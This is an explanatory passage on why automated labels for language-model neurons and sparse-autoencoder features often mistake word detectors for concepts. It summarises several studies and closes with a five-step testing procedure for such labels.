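Marking the active token helps the explainer find what matters, but it also makes the explainer more likely to write a label that names a word. In every example for unit B, the marked word is "bank", while the clues about rivers are unmarked and differ from passage to passage.

The explainer may describe the meaning of the marked word instead of the word itself. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. An existing method had labelled it a feature for third-person singular verbs, which leaves out both the word and the setting. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature.

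Using only the strongest examples can also make a label too narrow. EleutherAI discusses a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If all the top examples happen to contain "don't", the label may leave out "won't". The label will be too broad, just "stop", if the explainer uses only the marked token.

In EleutherAI's tests on GPT-2, labels based on the top examples were worse than labels based on examples from the whole range of activations. Sampling from the whole range is now common, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as part of a typical process. Sampling this way would help with "won't" but not with unit B, because it still leaves out the passages where "bank" appears without activating the unit.

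More instructions don't necessarily help. When EleutherAI asked the explainer model to reason step by step, it tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels.

### One unit, several corpora

The corpus can lead someone to mistake a word detector for a context unit, or the reverse. A detector for the word "stock" would look like a cooking unit on a corpus of recipes and like a finance unit on business news. A unit for cooking might look like a detector for "stock" if the corpus had few other cooking words.

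Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how much the apparent meaning of a unit can change. BERT is an older language model that reads a sentence in both directions. The team summarized each sentence with a vector from BERT's last layer and treated each of the vector's 768 coordinates as a unit. The paper calls these units neurons, but they are not MLP neurons.

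The Quora questions that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it described historical events and began with a date. The sentences from novels described a character taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who looked at only one of these corpora would have given the unit a clear but misleading label.

Two annotators read sets of ten top sentences for randomly chosen units. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. Across four corpora, each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average. But the top sentences for random directions in the same vector space also had patterns in 82% of sets. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit has a specific meaning.

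Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. Each corpus occupies its own region of the vector space, so the sentences furthest along a direction differ from one corpus to another. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often close to one another and share a topic. Finally, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

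The team also looked for units linked to particular words, by checking whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rose. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30% of unit-word pairs showed this pattern. Only 1.9% showed it in all four corpora, which is still far more than chance would produce. So some units track the same words in all four corpora, but a link found in one corpus usually fails in at least one other.

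These results concern whole sentences in one model. Neo and colleagues argue that the GPT-2 neurons they studied, which each promote one particular next word, should behave more consistently across collections of text. The prompts that most activated each neuron came from at least two collections. They accept that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

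### Checking the best explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on everything that fits the description and nothing else.

To test the first half of the claim, the team had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and write a sentence around each. The neuron fired on 64% of them, a precision of 0.64. To test the second half, the team collected text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the explanation. Half of it did, a recall of 0.50. The team counted any activation above zero as firing, which probably lowers the recall by including faint activations on unrelated text.

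The simulation scores did not predict which of these explanations were better. Their correlation with the combined measure of precision and recall was −0.1, although all 300 scores were high, which makes a strong correlation less likely.

Huang and colleagues describe how a poor explanation can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", which is half wrong. The score comes from five of the neuron's strongest examples and five random passages, so the mistake can affect the score only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

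One neuron's explanation, "days of the week", contains both kinds of error. It leaves out the context, since the neuron tended not to fire on a day unless the word before it was "on". It also leaves out other words that activated the neuron after "on", such as "Google" and "Facebook". Another neuron was described as responding to small or minor changes, but it responded just as strongly to major ones.

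Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons play the role their explanations suggest, using common concepts such as numbers, verbs and places. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the activations they have when the prompt says 2000 should change the answer to 2001.

On most tasks, the neurons with matching explanations changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen neurons, though the neurons for numbers did better. Neurons selected because their activations correlated with the relevant tokens changed the answer much more often than either group. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this correlation accounted for 80% of the effect. This simple correlation was therefore a better guide to which neurons mattered than GPT-4's explanations.

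Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the answer. This may be due more to the neurons than to their labels, because a model can spread a concept over hundreds of neurons.

### Good scores for random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, so its features are a useful test of the labelling process. Heap and colleagues found that features from random copies of Pythia often scored about as well as features from the trained models. The latest version of their paper limits this claim to average scores in many settings, and does not rule out that SAEs find learned features in trained models. The scores were most similar in the larger models. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in scores between trained and random one-layer models.

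Token features survive randomisation because each token still has its own fixed embedding. Heap and colleagues represent a vector as x = Dz, where z is a list of properties, most of them absent, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The random layer changes the directions but not the list z, so if z records which token is present, an SAE can still find one direction per token after the layer. The layer's nonlinear parts make this less exact, although the structure survived them in the team's toy experiments. The labels failed when each occurrence of a token got a new random embedding because the token then had no fixed direction for the SAE to find.

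An explainer's label can name a concept even when the feature fires on a particular word. One feature from a fully random network fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The random network can't have learned the concept of authority, and the three examples share only the string "Stark".

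Another feature, from a copy that kept its trained embeddings, fired on "hand". Its label begins "References to physical body parts or objects held in the hand", although three of the feature's five listed examples contain the phrase "on the other hand". The label still scored 0.917 on fuzzing, where 0.5 is chance, because the scorer only had to recognise that a mark on "hand" fitted the label better than marks on random words.

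Similar cases occur in trained models. The examples for one first-layer feature in Pythia-6.9B are all names such as "Kreep", "Kreiger" and "Kreber". Its label describes words that start with "Re" and often indicate repetition, return or renewal. The label scored 0.961, even though it adds a meaning that the names don't have and leaves out the "K".

Heap and colleagues also compared each feature's token entropy with its score. In random networks, features with higher entropy had lower scores, so the easily explained features were mostly tied to a few tokens. In the trained model, some features had both high entropy and high scores, meaning their labels correctly predict activations on many different tokens. An average score for the whole dictionary does not reveal this. These features are better candidates for concepts, although high entropy alone does not prove that they represent concepts.

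### Adding what the unit promotes

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues add information about a unit's effects. They give the explainer the tokens at the top and bottom of the unit's vocabulary projection. They also turn the unit up on 32 random prompts and list the tokens whose logits change most.

One of their features is most active in passages about bidding and competition, so a label based on those passages describes it as a business feature. But when the feature is active, it makes the model more likely to predict "war". Together, the passages and this effect suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "bidding war" and "culture war".

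The team tested the labels in two ways. For the trigger, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and a label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the effect, a judge read three sets of text, one written with the unit turned up and two with other units turned up, and had to match the label to the right set. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. These are the percentages of labels that passed:

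| Source of the label | Gemma-2-2B features: trigger | Gemma-2-2B features: effect | Llama-3.1-8B features: trigger | Llama-3.1-8B features: effect | Llama-3.1-8B Instruct neurons: trigger | Llama-3.1-8B Instruct neurons: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 56.6 | 49.2 | 30.3 | 71.8 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 | 56.5 | 18.2 | 64.2 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| Changes in logits | 44.7 | 54.9 | 21.4 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
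| All three together | 66.6 | 64.9 | 36.0 | 71.2 | 86.2 | 41.8 |

The features in the table come from SAEs on the residual stream. For Gemma, combining the three sources improved both results by at least eight points over the best single source. The benefit is less consistent elsewhere. The strongest examples alone predicted the effect as well as the combination did for the Llama features, and the vocabulary projection alone predicted it better than the combination for the Llama neurons.

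Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the test of effects as fairly noisy and the labels as sensitive to the prompt's wording. A list of tokens also can't describe features that aren't naturally expressed in words, such as those that track position. Knowing that a unit promotes "war" doesn't show whether one word or a whole situation activates it. The method mainly corrects labels that confuse a unit's trigger with its effect.

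Prompts based on a feature's output tokens did reveal some triggers that a corpus had missed. The team tried such prompts on 1,850 Gemma features that Neuronpedia listed as dead, meaning that they never fired on its corpus. The prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features and 9% of the MLP features. Of the activated features, 73% responded to just the start-of-text marker and one other token. Many of these features apparently respond to rare tokens, but some may have fired by chance because the team tried well over a thousand prompts per feature.

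### Relying on a label

A wrong label matters most when someone uses the unit to monitor or control a model. Suppose a company monitors messages with a feature labelled "threats of violence" that really detects the word "kill". If 100 of the messages are threats and half of those contain the word, the monitor misses 50 threats. If 500 messages contain "kill", including some about video games or having time to kill, then 450 of the monitor's 500 alarms are false.

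The reasoning features described earlier show both failures. Many of them respond to inserted cue words and miss passages that express the same reasoning differently. Steering can fail in the same way. When Ronge and colleagues turned down a feature labelled as references to coffee, the model stopped writing "coffin".

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured how often features with concept labels miss the same meaning in another form. Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Converting one alphabet to the other changes the tokens but not the words. The test covered Gemma-3-27B features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described content. The table gives the percentage of cases in which these features failed to fire:

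| Layer | English paraphrase | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The features usually fire in all three languages, so they are not simple word detectors. But the difference between the two alphabets can't come from meaning, and it grows with depth. Karne suggests that the features work best on the kinds of text that were most common in training. Someone who relied on a "deception" feature might therefore miss deception in Serbian, and the label would not show this limitation.

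The miss rates may be too high, because Karne recorded features only at the last token of each sentence. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" might have fired earlier in the sentence, or a related feature might have fired in its place. A practical monitor would usually check every token, so it could miss less.

Some researchers already treat labels as provisional. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses them as brief aids to reading a table of features, not as definitive names.

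### When a list of words is better

Calling a unit a word detector is often correct, even if it can sound like a failure to find something deeper. In tests by Huang and colleagues, explanations based on the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the others. They are also easier to check, because a short program can decide whether a text contains a given word or prefix, whereas deciding whether a text is about "economic development" requires another language model.

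Vague labels are hard to disprove. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Huang and colleagues point out that this label could refer to Italian food, pizza ingredients or both. They suggest that it might be better to write explanations in a programming language.

In the random networks, one feature fired on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". Its label begins "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts" and goes on to mention places, people and time. "The token 'lat'" would be shorter and much more accurate. In the trained model, a feature fired on part of "Procter" in five passages about Procter & Gamble, but its label described fragments of words, often function words, and included neither the word nor the context.

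Token tables also take little compute, since one pass over a corpus can fill them for every unit. At 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that writing labels for a million features would cost $160 with GPT-4o mini, and that simulation scoring would cost $4,700. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimates were $3,400 and $96,000.

### A short testing procedure

Five tests can catch most of these mistakes:

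1. **Token baseline.** Compare the label's predictions with those of a token table. If the label does no better, there is no evidence yet that it adds anything.

2. **Isolated tokens.** Run the unit's strongest tokens without meaningful context. EleutherAI places each one among 19 random tokens and counts how often the feature still fires. This avoids the unusual behaviour of models at the very start of a text. In GPT-2, a substantial share of early features passed as independent of context.

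3. **Paraphrases.** Express the same content without the words that activate the unit, and have people check that the meaning survived. Karne's reviewers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases unchanged, but only 71% of the Serbian ones.

4. **Word-matched negatives.** Collect passages that contain the trigger word but not the supposed concept or context. If unit B's inactive passages in a detection test all contain "bank" in its financial sense, the label "the word bank" gets all of them wrong, and its average accuracy over active and inactive passages falls to 50%.

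5. **Random-model control.** Train the same kind of SAE on a copy of the model with random weights, and label and score its features in the same way. If the scores are similar, a high score is not evidence of a learned concept. This tests the labelling process as a whole, so it can't settle what an individual unit represents.

The second, third and fourth tests would give these results for the three imaginary units:

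| Test | Unit A: every "bank" | Unit B: "bank" in river text | Unit C: "bank" or "shore" in river text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" among random tokens | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| River text with "shore" instead of "bank" | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| "bank" in financial text | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

The paraphrase test gives the same result for units A and B, and the other two tests give the same results for B and C, so telling all three units apart requires at least two of the tests.
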